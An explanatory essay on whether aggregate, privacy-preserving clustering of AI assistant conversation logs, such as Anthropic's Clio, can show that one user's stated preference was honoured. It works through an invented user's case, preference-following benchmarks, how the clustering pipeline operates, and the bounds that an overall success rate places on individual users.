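# Can aggregate analysis of AI conversation logs show that one user's preferences were honoured?

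## What it means to honour a stated preference

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs, built on large language models, that answer people's requests in conversation. The companies that provide them hold far more conversations than anyone could read, so some use aggregate analysis to learn how the assistants behave. Software groups many users' conversations by similarity (a step called clustering), and the company releases only counts and descriptions of the groups, which keeps any one person's words out of the published result. If a user has told her assistant how to treat her, can a result about groups show that it did as she asked?

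Whether an assistant honoured a user's preference depends on what counts as honouring it. In an invented example, a user named Ines tells her assistant in January never to bring up calories or her weight. The request matters in 40 later conversations, and the assistant breaks it in 6 of them, including 5 of the first 10. One could fairly say that the assistant mostly honoured her preference, or that it didn't, because she said never. One could perhaps also say that it did after the early conversations, since it broke the request in only one of the last 30.

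### Where people state preferences, and what a log records

A stated preference is something a user has told an assistant about how it should treat them. Users can state preferences in the chat itself or in custom instructions, a standing text that the service passes to the model with every new conversation. They also rely on memory, the information an assistant keeps about a user and draws on later, and on privacy settings, which govern what the company may do with their chats.

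Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell their assistants. One participant had put access needs into the assistant's standing instructions. Another, who is blind, preferred to have nothing on file and so repeated the same request, for no stray asterisks, at the start of every session. A third told the assistant to remember things and then corrected the mistakes in its memory. Ines typed her request into a chat, so it can affect a conversation in March only if the assistant's memory carries it over.

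A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an assistant wrote to each other. Companies keep most logs private. The largest public collection of ordinary use is WildChat, which was gathered by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) puts its size at just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Transcripts like these contain the messages but may not include the custom instructions, memory entries or privacy settings in force at the time, and those may be what matters for a question about stated preferences.

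### The parts of the definition

An assistant honours a stated preference on a given occasion when it acts on that preference within the scope the user gave it.

An occasion is a conversation in which the preference applies, so that the assistant can either honour or break it. A chat about a week of dinners can show whether the assistant honoured Ines's request, but a chat about a spreadsheet formula can't. The choice of occasions therefore affects the success rate. If Ines had held 400 conversations in all, counting every one would give a success rate of 98.5% with 6 breaches, compared with 85% for the 40 relevant conversations. Researchers who build tests can choose questions to which the preference applies. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote their questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user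 who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. With real conversations, somebody has to judge whether the subject could have come up, which is hard. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a user whose fear of deep water, after a near-drowning, is on file. The user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration and gets a warning about the phobia. A list of risky conversations drawn up in advance would probably have left out film recommendations. So any conversation in which the assistant does raise the forbidden subject has to count as an occasion, whatever the conversation was about.

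Scope is what the request covers. Ines spoke of *her* weight, so her request doesn't cover the weight of a parcel or a suitcase. She spoke of calories without qualification, but if she later asks how many calories her father's hospital meals contain, she presumably wants an answer.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a study of how models lose track of earlier instructions, treats a persistent constraint as binding until the user updates or revokes it. This rule fits Ines's preference, because she said "never" and gave no end date. The assistant is still bound by it even though she hasn't mentioned it since January. Models can lose track of constraints even within a single conversation. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, they followed user constraints less accurately as the conversation went on. Resetting the constraints midway restored the initial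 accuracy, but it then declined faster than before.

People also change their minds. *HorizonBench* (2026) reports that all 25 models it tested did worse when a preference had changed than when it had stayed the same, and that models tended to answer with the old preference. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) sets out to measure instructions that keep shaping answers after the user has revoked them. If Ines decides in June that calories are fine again, an assistant that keeps avoiding them is not honouring her current preference, though anyone counting mentions of calories would find no violations.

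A preference can also conflict with a later request, the company's own rules or the facts of the situation. Taheri and colleagues interviewed someone who was pleased that an assistant remembered their body weight when they discussed medication doses. Suppose Ines asks about a drug whose dose depends on weight. The assistant cannot help her properly without mentioning her weight. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* avoids this problem by including only constraints that some answer could satisfy at every point in the test, along with the immediate request. In real conversations, such an answer may not exist. An assistant that asks for her weight only in that case has overridden her preference for a reason she would probably accept, which seems different from neglecting it.

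The last element is the standard of success. Ines's own judgement should decide whether "a light supper" or "guilt-free brownies" brings up her weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way to learn such judgements by asking users to assess responses that use memory in different ways, with no fixed rule about when personal information is welcome. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how assistants handle sensitive history, does use a fixed rule, but declares it as a policy choice because what is welcome varies across users, cultures and products.

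### Three claims that sound alike

With those parts in place, the fair answers to the question about Ines come apart into claims of different kinds.

The narrowest claim is that the assistant honoured the preference on one occasion. In principle, someone who can read that conversation and knows what the user requested can determine whether the claim is true. Ines's case involves 40 such claims, and 34 are true.

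A larger claim is that the assistant honoured the preference for this user throughout. Establishing this requires checking all 40 conversations, and because Ines said "never", a single breach makes it false. The claim can be weakened to "nearly always" or "reliably after the first ten", but whoever makes it has to say which version they mean. The assistant honoured her preference on 85% of the 40 occasions, with 50% over the first ten and about 97% over the last thirty. A summary that gives only one of these figures could mislead her in either direction.

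The third claim is that assistants honour preferences of this kind at a given rate across users. Aggregate analysis is designed to measure such rates without identifying any of them. If the rate across all users were 85%, Ines's rate would match the average, even though the assistant had six times raised the one subject she asked it to avoid.

### Where the evidence lies

Preferences also differ so much in what it would take to check them that it makes little sense to treat "preference following" as one measurable thing.

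| Where the evidence lies | Examples | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| In a single answer | "Reply in Portuguese"; "no asterisks" | The request and the answer |
| In the whole history | "Never mention my weight" | Every relevant conversation since the request |
| In a judgement of quality | "Be blunt"; "be constructive" | A standard, ideally the user's own |
| Inside the company | "Do not train on my chats" | The company's records and systems |

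It is easy to check whether an assistant honoured a request about language or format, and a short program could often do it. "Be blunt" is harder to check because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was blunt, and the user may disagree with both. If the request was about training, the user can't tell whether the company honoured it from the assistant's answers, even if she reads all of them.

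Ines's request belongs to the second row. One bad conversation would refute the claim that the assistant never mentioned her weight, but confirming it takes the complete record. Requests of the form "do not mention X" also seem to fail more often when X is the natural thing to say. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a single word, as when someone asks for the capital of France and bans the word "Paris". The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it had little pull towards the forbidden word, and in 44% when the pull was strong. A ban on one word in a one-line question is very different from Ines's request about her dinners, so the percentages will not carry over, but the pattern may well. If so, breaches are most likely in conversations about diets or running plans, where calories come up naturally and where she would least like to read about them.

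### Hard cases

Some conversations fit the definition badly, and they are worth going through because any method of counting has to put them somewhere.

Ines asks for a lentil soup recipe and gets one with no calories in it. The assistant may have acted on her request to leave them out, or it may have omitted them by luck, since recipes may often come without calorie counts. Strictly, an assistant that omits them by luck has not acted on her preference. RealPref, a test in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference and, separately, on alignment with it. An answer that leaves out something the user dislikes can score 4 for alignment but only 1 for awareness. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) withheld the stored preference from six models, and the answers still scored 11 to 16 out of 100 for matching it.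 Those were positive tastes, such as a fondness for one kind of coffee. The figure must be far higher for requests to leave something out, since most answers leave most things out. Luck and obedience look the same in a transcript, and Ines did get what she wanted, so the practical course is to count her preference as honoured and accept that her 34 good conversations somewhat overstate how often the assistant acted on it.

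The awareness score is highest for answers that mention the user's preference and build on it. That is reasonable for most preferences, but it would reward an assistant for giving Ines the soup recipe with a note that it has left out the calories, as she prefers, even though the note itself breaches her preference.

An assistant can also apply a preference where it does not belong. A participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues kept a nutrition persona in one assistant, separate from everything else. When they asked for somewhere to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected that the suggestion did not fit their diet. Another assistant had learned that the same person's caregivers prepare things in the morning. From then on, its reminders to drink water ended with an instruction to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Ines's assistant would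 be making the same mistake if it refused to give the calories in her father's hospital meals. There would be no preference to honour in that case, so the error would belong with neither the 34 nor the 6, and a count with only two columns would miss it.

Suppose that in one of the six bad conversations the assistant prints a calorie count under a curry recipe, and Ines likes the curry and writes back to say thanks. Any measure of satisfaction will record a success, even though the assistant ignored her request. She can waive that request whenever she likes, but she doesn't waive it by thanking the assistant for the curry.

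### How often assistants fail

Tests of preference following suggest that failure is common, though the type of failure that researchers report has changed.

PrefEval, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, is an early reference point for testing whether models follow a user's preferences. It has 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics, each in three forms (one flat statement and two kinds of hint), which makes 3,000 pairs of preference and question. They put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question and had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the answers; when they checked 200 of its verdicts by hand, 5% were wrong. With ten turns of unrelated conversation in between, most of the ten models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time. On restaurant questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 7% of the time and OpenAI's o1-preview 50%. A one-sentence reminder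 to consider the user's preferences raised those rates to 91% and 98%, so the two models could evidently find the preference but had not used it. With 300 turns in between, o1-preview still reached 98% with the reminder, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 5%.

For every question in PrefEval, an answer given without considering the user's preference would violate it. Many questions in ordinary conversation carry no such risk, so these figures do not mean that assistants of that period ignored nine requests in ten.

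RealPref is a more realistic successor. Guo and colleagues invented 100 users, each with a biography and ten preferences. They gave each user three more preferences that a reader could reasonably infer from those ten, making 1,300 in all. The users express their original preferences in four ways, ranging from a direct statement to experiences recounted over several sessions without saying what they like. Filler conversation lengthens the history from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 247,000. The team tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3.

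Models followed preferences less well as histories grew longer and as users became less direct. The decline with length was statistically significant at every step for the two GPT-5 models and less consistent for the others. Guo and colleagues suspect that indirectness made less difference to weaker models because they were hardly using preferences to begin with. When users had only hinted, GPT-5 mini judged correctly whether a suggestion suited them 81.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Ines said outright what she wanted, which puts her in the easiest of the four groups, but her difficulty is the amount of history between January and the current conversation.

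One of the team's side experiments gives reason to be cautious about tests in general. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the multiple-choice questions without any conversation history. It got 56% right, where chance would give 25%, apparently by picking the option that looked different from the rest.

Both of these tests mostly reward using what the user said. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, RPEval, that also penalises using it at the wrong time. RPEval gives a model a request and a remembered preference and asks whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For instance, a user might ask for audio to fall asleep to when the remembered preference is for music with a strong beat. Where the right choice was to ignore the memory, people got it right 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3,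 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the models had instructions to judge whether each memory applied. With between three and eight irrelevant memories at once, people dismissed all of them 75% of the time and GPT-5 never did. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this. Their results support that only in part, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, came last among the models with one irrelevant memory and first with several.

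Those models are from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence for newer ones is PairPref, from September 2026. It covers eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.6. Lu and colleagues keep the preference and the wording of the request the same and change only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide one answer and not the other. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter, first with plenty of credit and then with just enough for the self-serve urn. The preference should not guide the answer in the second case, but Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and having coffee later at another shop.

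Across 1,227 such pairs, the models got both written answers right in 3.6% (Grok 4.6) to 18.3% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of the pairs that could be scored. They applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's result from 17.9% to 26.8%, which is still poor. The models generally used the preference when it belonged in the answer, but PairPref gave it to them directly, so it cannot show whether newer assistants have also stopped losing requests over long histories. It does suggest that, for current models, applying preferences where they don't belong is at least as much of a concern as ignoring them.

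HUSH-Bench comes closest to Ines's situation. Xu and colleagues wrote 2,400 harmless requests, such as one for a quiet Saturday plan, and paired each with a history containing one sensitive disclosure that the request gave no reason to mention. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how far they drew on past information unasked. Without access to the history, all four models scored near zero. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 8.9 and 26.6 depending on the memory system, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B scored between 51.3 and 83.0. The users in these histories had not asked the models to avoid mentioning the disclosures, so the scores measure the default behaviour that a request like Ines's has to overcome. Adding one sentence urging restraint had a strong effect, which is somewhat encouraging for her.

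### Why the true answer is usually missing

All these researchers could mark an answer right or wrong because they had written the preferences themselves. A real user's conversations generally lack this ground truth, meaning a trustworthy record of what was right in each case.

Part of the trouble is that users often do not report failures. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It marked 62,557 as containing a failure, and 79% of those failures were silent, meaning the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. A monitor that waited for complaints or corrections would have caught 12% (the rest were mixed). The 79% partly reflects the length of the conversations, because most in WildChat end after one message and one reply. Among longer conversations, the silent share was 50%. The models in those logs were also old. When the researchers gave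 2,000 of the same opening messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 itself, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures were still of the silent kind.

The interviews by Taheri and colleagues show that users can be dissatisfied without telling the assistant. Five of the 12 participants had seen an assistant ignore a physical limitation they had told it about. The assistant advised one of them, a wheelchair user, to get up and take a walk, and the user remembered thinking "You idiot, you know this stuff about me." The same person no longer corrects the advice about bottle caps and just scrolls past it, which looks like acceptance in a log. Ines might do the same with a calorie count, or might skim the recipe and never see it.

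An outsider also doesn't know what Ines meant. In the WildChat study, a model labelled other people's conversations. A second model agreed with it 94% of the time on whether and how a conversation had failed, which is good evidence that the two models apply the labels similarly, but no user confirmed the labels. A stated preference is even harder for an outsider to judge, because the request and the breach may be in different conversations. Ines made her request in January, and the breach may be in a March conversation that contains a recipe, a calorie count and nothing to suggest that the count was unwelcome. Even someone who had both conversations would have to guess whether "a lighter option" counts as bringing up her weight, so her figure of 6 in 40 is exact only because she is an invented example.

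## How conversation logs are studied by clustering

The logs kept by the company behind Ines's assistant may well contain both pieces of evidence, her January request and the March recipe, but aggregate analysis never compares them. Perhaps the best-documented system for such analysis belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explained in *Clio* how the system works. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

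### From a conversation to a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues studied what people used Claude for by sampling a million conversations at random from eight days in October 2024. For some other analyses, they sampled individual replies at random and kept the conversations containing them, which made long conversations more likely to be selected. Both methods produce a sample of separate conversations.

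Suppose, for illustration, that a study samples one in a hundred conversations from two weeks in March. Ines's January request falls outside that period. Most of the six failures to honour it probably do too, because they came early. Even if all six fell within those two weeks, the sample would have only a 6% chance of including any of them and a one-in-a-trillion chance of including them all. Suppose it includes one, the conversation in which the assistant printed a calorie count under a curry recipe and Ines thanked it for the curry.

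A model then reads each conversation in the sample and answers a fixed set of questions, called facets. A program can compute a few of these, such as the number of messages, but most, such as the conversation's language or the task the user wanted done, require a model. In 2024 the model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small and cheap. Its instructions for free-text answers were to write at most two sentences and leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. The system counts answers that are numbers or choices from a list, and clusters those that are free text.

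For Ines's conversation, the answer to the facet about tasks might be "The task is to provide a recipe for a vegetable curry." This is accurate and omits her name, as it should. It also omits the calorie count, because nothing in the conversation marks the count as important. The later steps work from this sentence rather than from the conversation itself.

The model had access to Ines's request only if something had carried it into the March conversation. An assistant with memory may insert notes about the user as text that she doesn't see. Tamkin and colleagues mention special handling for inserted material such as system prompts (standing instructions to the model), but they don't describe it. If the assistant had a note of the request and didn't follow it, a facet designed to check for this could perhaps detect the failure, but the conversation would contain no evidence of the request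 if the assistant had lost it.

Next, a second, smaller model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that a computer can sort the answers by meaning. This model has learned from a great deal of text to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The numbers work like coordinates. If each answer had only two, you could plot them all on paper, and "a recipe for a vegetable curry" would be close to "a recipe for lentil soup" and far from "an error in a spreadsheet formula". Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, and a program measures the distances between them in much the same way.

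A method called k-means then divides the points into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It places k centres on the map and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and reassigns the points, repeating both steps until no point changes group. Take four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, with two centres that start at 1 and 2. At first, the point at 1 is in one group and the other three are in the second, so the second centre moves to their average, 7. The point at 2 is now nearer to the first centre and switches groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the process stops. In effect, the method searches for groups that make the sum of ‖x − m(x)‖² over all points small, where x is a point and m(x) is the centre of its group.

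Every point ends up in exactly one group, even if it doesn't fit any of them. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form more of a continuum than a set of separate clumps, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary. They use up to many thousands of groups but keep the exact number secret, because publishing it would help people who abuse the service work out how much they could do without forming a group of their own.

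The system then applies an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and of different accounts that a cluster must contain. The curry conversation passes because thousands of other people wanted recipes. Even if all six of Ines's failures had entered the sample, and some facet had separated them from the larger group that would otherwise hide them, they would form a cluster of six conversations from one account, which the threshold is designed to remove.

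Another model, the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. Its prompt includes 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it, so that the description can capture what sets the cluster apart. Ines's answer is unlikely to be among the 50 from inside the cluster, and even if it were, the description would still be meant to summarise what most of those answers had in common.

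In a final privacy check, the system rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (could identify nobody) and removes clusters that contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues traced 5,000 conversations through the pipeline, they found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

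Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories for them, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. It repeats this until a few dozen top-level categories remain. The curry conversation might end up under a heading like "Give cooking and nutrition advice", along with a very large number of others in which someone asked for a recipe and received one.

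The system never reads two of Ines's conversations together. It uses the account each came from to apply the threshold, but not to connect her January conversations with those from March. This is deliberate. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, promises that research of this kind means "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior", though a separate version for safety enforcement can link results to accounts.

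### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on chats whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and investment, and had Claude write 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to the topic that fitted it best. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats covering 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right.

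Reviewers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations about several things, where the model left out some of the user's requests. If Ines had written "I've asked you not to bring that up" halfway through a long chat about dinner, a summary could easily have omitted it.

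These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, although model-generated chats may be tidier than real ones. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that the published accuracy figures came from facets about a conversation's topic. Researchers should not cite them for facets that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the 2024 paper did not validate. Whether an assistant honoured a stated preference is a question about a model's behaviour, so the 94% figure is not evidence that Clio could answer it, even for a single conversation that contained both the request and the breach.

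### What outside researchers could see

The guidance came from a pilot in spring 2026, which Anthropic (2026) described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool.

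The researchers wrote the facets and Anthropic ran them. What came back was a set of categories with descriptions and the share of conversations in each, after a privacy review and with a small number of categories altered or removed. The researchers never saw a conversation. (Nor could outside testers identify any user from the results.)

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the Stanford results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. Their data covered 249,834 conversations, 17 facets and 891 clusters, and each record described a cluster. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 22.3% of those, or about 11% of all conversations, the user responded by repeating or rewording the request. This is the pilot's closest measure of how often people had to ask twice. But most of these requests presumably concerned the task at hand,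 and the researchers could not read individual conversations to check whether the assistant complied the second time. They acknowledge that cluster-level data rules out studying how individual conversations unfold.

It also makes mistakes in the wording of a facet hard to notice. A badly phrased question still gets an answer for every conversation, and the answers form neat categories with plausible names. A researcher would normally read some of the conversations and see that the categories didn't fit, but nobody can do that with Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside studies would have been unworkable if every revision had needed a privacy review.

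The partners tried out their questions on WildChat instead, because its conversations are public. The Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with a model's. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the prompts until the model matched every label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had used the same conversations to fix the prompts. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in four. WildChat conversations are also not much like Claude's, and Anthropic reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. It withheld one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased.

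### Forced answers

A facet is badly worded if it requires a judgement about every conversation, because Claude will supply one even when there is nothing to judge. Anthropic gives the example of a facet for which Claude must infer the user's attitude to running from anything in the conversation. In the example, a user asks for book recommendations, and Claude concludes that they dislike running because they seem to prefer sitting down.

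The mistake does more harm when the facet is about faults. Claude will find something wrong with a good conversation if it is asked to look for faults, and when thousands of these small complaints are clustered, the description can make them sound serious. Anthropic says that mere agreement with a user may end up described as "uncritical sycophancy". This is partly because the prompt for naming clusters slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That helps a safety team avoid missing problems, but it makes the clusters a poor basis for estimating how often something goes wrong.

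"Which of the user's preferences did the assistant fail to honour?" would be a bad facet for the question about Ines because it assumes that the assistant failed. Her chat about a spreadsheet formula might be labelled as a failure to respect a preference for short answers that she had never expressed.

Anthropic recommends an explicit "not applicable" option, or a separate filter to select the relevant conversations first. For counts, it recommends a fixed list of answers over free text. Two runs on the same conversations will cluster free text differently, and a difference in size between two clusters may result from how Claude phrased its summaries. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per facet, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

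### The best facet for the purpose

The facet closest to the question about Ines should rely on what the user wrote, because that calls for less judgement than deciding whether the assistant behaved well. A reasonable version is "Did the user repeat an earlier request about how the assistant should treat them?"

| Answer | When the model should choose it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated within this conversation | The earlier request appears further up | "Shorter, please, as I said" |
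| Repeated from another conversation | The user says they have asked before | "I've told you not to mention calories" |
| Asked once | There is a request, with no sign of an earlier one | "Please don't use asterisks" |
| Not applicable | There is no such request | A recipe, then "thanks" |

A second, free-text facet could then record what the user had asked for, but only for conversations in the first two rows.

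This analysis would be worth running because it would estimate how often people visibly have to repeat themselves and which requests they repeat most. Running it again on a new sample after a new model is released could show whether such repetition had become more or less common. People could test the first row on WildChat, where both the request and its repetition are visible. The second row would be harder to test there because most WildChat conversations are short.

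But suppose that all 40 of Ines's conversations somehow got into the sample, and that she complained in only one of the six bad ones. The complaint goes into the second row. The five silent failures, including the curry, go into the last row. So do the 34 conversations in which the assistant did as she asked, because she had no reason to mention her request in those either. As a result, 39 of her 40 conversations receive the same answer, although the assistant failed in five of them.

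Potts and Sudhof found that most failures in WildChat drew no reaction from the user, which suggests that the facet would miss most broken preferences. It would also count some repetitions that are not failures. The blind participant who asked for no stray asterisks at the start of every session did so by choice, not because an assistant had ignored the preference. If that user said "as always, no asterisks", the conversation would still be counted in the second row.

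Changes over time would also be ambiguous. If the share of repeated requests halved in a year, the assistant might have improved, or users might have given up asking, like the participant who now scrolls past the advice about bottle caps.

A more ambitious facet could have Claude judge whether the assistant did something the user had asked it not to do. This would catch silent failures when the request and the breach were in the same conversation, but somebody would first have to validate Claude's judgements of the assistant's behaviour. The facet would still miss every breach of a request made in another conversation, including all six breaches of the request Ines made in January.

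### What the method is good at

Clustering is still a very good way to find common patterns that nobody thought to look for.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of requests, from many different accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led Anthropic to a network of coordinated accounts, which it removed. Another analysis compared Claude's ratings of how worrying conversations were with what Anthropic's automatic safety filters had flagged. It showed that the filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with job applications and people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Probably no one would have thought to write a test for the second mistake in advance.

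Clustering can also reveal needs that an assistant isn't meeting. Shao and colleagues found a group of users who pasted in text or uploaded screenshots because the assistant could not open the links they shared. A company could act on this finding without knowing who the users were.

Conversation logs can also be used to compare models. METR's sample covered use before and after the release of a new Claude model, and its early results, as Anthropic summarises them, suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The estimate depends on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked similar guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they correlated, which gives the comparison some support.

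Something similar could work for stated preferences. PrefEval covers 20 everyday topics chosen by its designers, but clusters drawn from real conversations could reveal requests that no designer had thought of. If a change made an assistant slightly worse at following requests about food, it would look like bad luck to any one user but might be obvious across 250,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

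According to the Clio paper, the system finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding rare ones, however serious, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent.

I think the second limit matters more for Ines.

She said "never", so showing that the assistant honoured her request means showing that something didn't happen. If a study returned no cluster about unwanted calorie counts, there might have been no such conversations, or too few to pass the threshold. The summaries might also have left out the calorie counts, in which case the conversations would be grouped with other recipe conversations.

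### Fixed categories, and users followed over time

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main study of its own logs, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) wrote categories beforehand and had models sort messages into them, instead of using clustering. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software first removed identifying details, and none of the researchers read any messages. In 49% of messages the user wanted information or advice, in 40% they wanted a task done, and in 11% they expressed themselves without asking for anything. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

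Fixed categories give steadier counts than clusters, but they can only include what someone thought of. A classifier may need little context for its own purpose. The one in the study was given the ten messages before the sampled one, because a message like "10 more" means nothing by itself. Ten messages would probably include all of Ines's curry conversation but nothing from January.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. No result from that sample could show whether the company had honoured this choice, because the sample included none of the users who had made it.

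Neither system tracks how a user is treated from one conversation to the next, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, linked each user's conversations. They studied all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot had over six months of 2024. They divided each user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

Individual users' habits hardly changed. Their sentences, for example, grew 6–10% longer over the course of their use, while the change across the whole population was about three times as large. Most of the population trend came from new users who wrote differently from the start. By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found that growth in use outside work came mainly from changes among people who had signed up at the same time. The overall trend looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to follow the same users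 over time to tell which explanation is right.

Hicke and Tomlinson also tried to measure whether the assistant had completed the user's task. They independently labelled 300 WildChat conversations and agreed on only 62%. The model's labels matched one of them 52% of the time and the other 39%. The sample included an unusually large share of difficult cases, and they estimate that agreement on a normal mix would be 72% and 81%. Much of the disagreement came from conversations with no real task, such as a user just saying "Hi". Deciding whether an assistant honoured a preference seems at least as hard.

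Still, their design compares early conversations with late ones, which is what Ines's case most needs. If someone had labelled her 40 conversations correctly, that comparison would pick up the improvement from five failures in the first ten to one in the last thirty. But to protect users, the researchers publish only averages over more than 200 people, and they acknowledge that individuals may be changing in different directions without the average showing it. If another user's assistant had started well and then got worse by the same amount, the two changes would cancel out in the published average.

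## What a success rate across users says about one user

An average can hide differences between users even when nobody's treatment changes over time. Suppose a company has 10,000 users, each with 20 occasions on which a stated preference applies, and it checks all 200,000 occasions. The assistant honoured the preference on 95% of them, which leaves 10,000 failures.

Those failures could be spread evenly, so that the assistant failed every user exactly once, or concentrated, so that it failed 500 users on all twenty of their occasions and never failed the other 9,500. The company would publish 95% in either case, but the share of users the assistant never failed would be 0% in the first case and 95% in the second. If every occasion carried an independent 5% risk of failure, that share would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

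The average is one failure per user in each case, but when failures are concentrated, no user has exactly one. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, an article on studying patients one at a time, makes the same point about medicine, that a result that is true on average may not be true of most people, particularly when they fall into two or three distinct groups.

### What the rate settles

If N users each have n occasions, and the assistant fails on a share f of all occasions, there are fNn failures. Each user can have at most n failures, so the assistant must have failed at least fN users. Each user it failed had at least one failure, so it failed at most fNn users, or N if that is smaller. The share of users it never failed therefore lies between 1 − min(1, fn) and 1 − f.

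With 10,000 users and 20 occasions each, this gives:

| Occasions honoured | Failures | Never failed, at least | Never failed, if failures are random | Never failed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 2,000 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

So a very high rate can support a strong claim about users as a group. At 99.9%, the company can truthfully claim, without collecting any more data, that at least 98% of users never experienced a failure. The claim is weaker when users have longer histories. If everyone had 40 occasions, as Ines does, a rate of 99% would guarantee only that at least 60% of users never experienced one.

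We can infer almost nothing about one named user from the success rate. Every row has at least 200 failures, so any particular user could have had anywhere from 0 to 20. The rate limits how many failures one user could have had only when the whole population has fewer than 20, which means a success rate above 99.99%.

Counting failures per user helps most. If the company also reports that the assistant failed 2,000 users at least once, then exactly 80% of users had no failures, and the affected users had five each on average. Some may have had many more, since up to 421 of them could have had failures on all twenty occasions while each of the other affected users had at least one. Publishing how many users had no failures, one failure, and so on would remove that uncertainty too. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) argue that anyone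 in psychology who says how widespread an effect is should have counted the people who show it.

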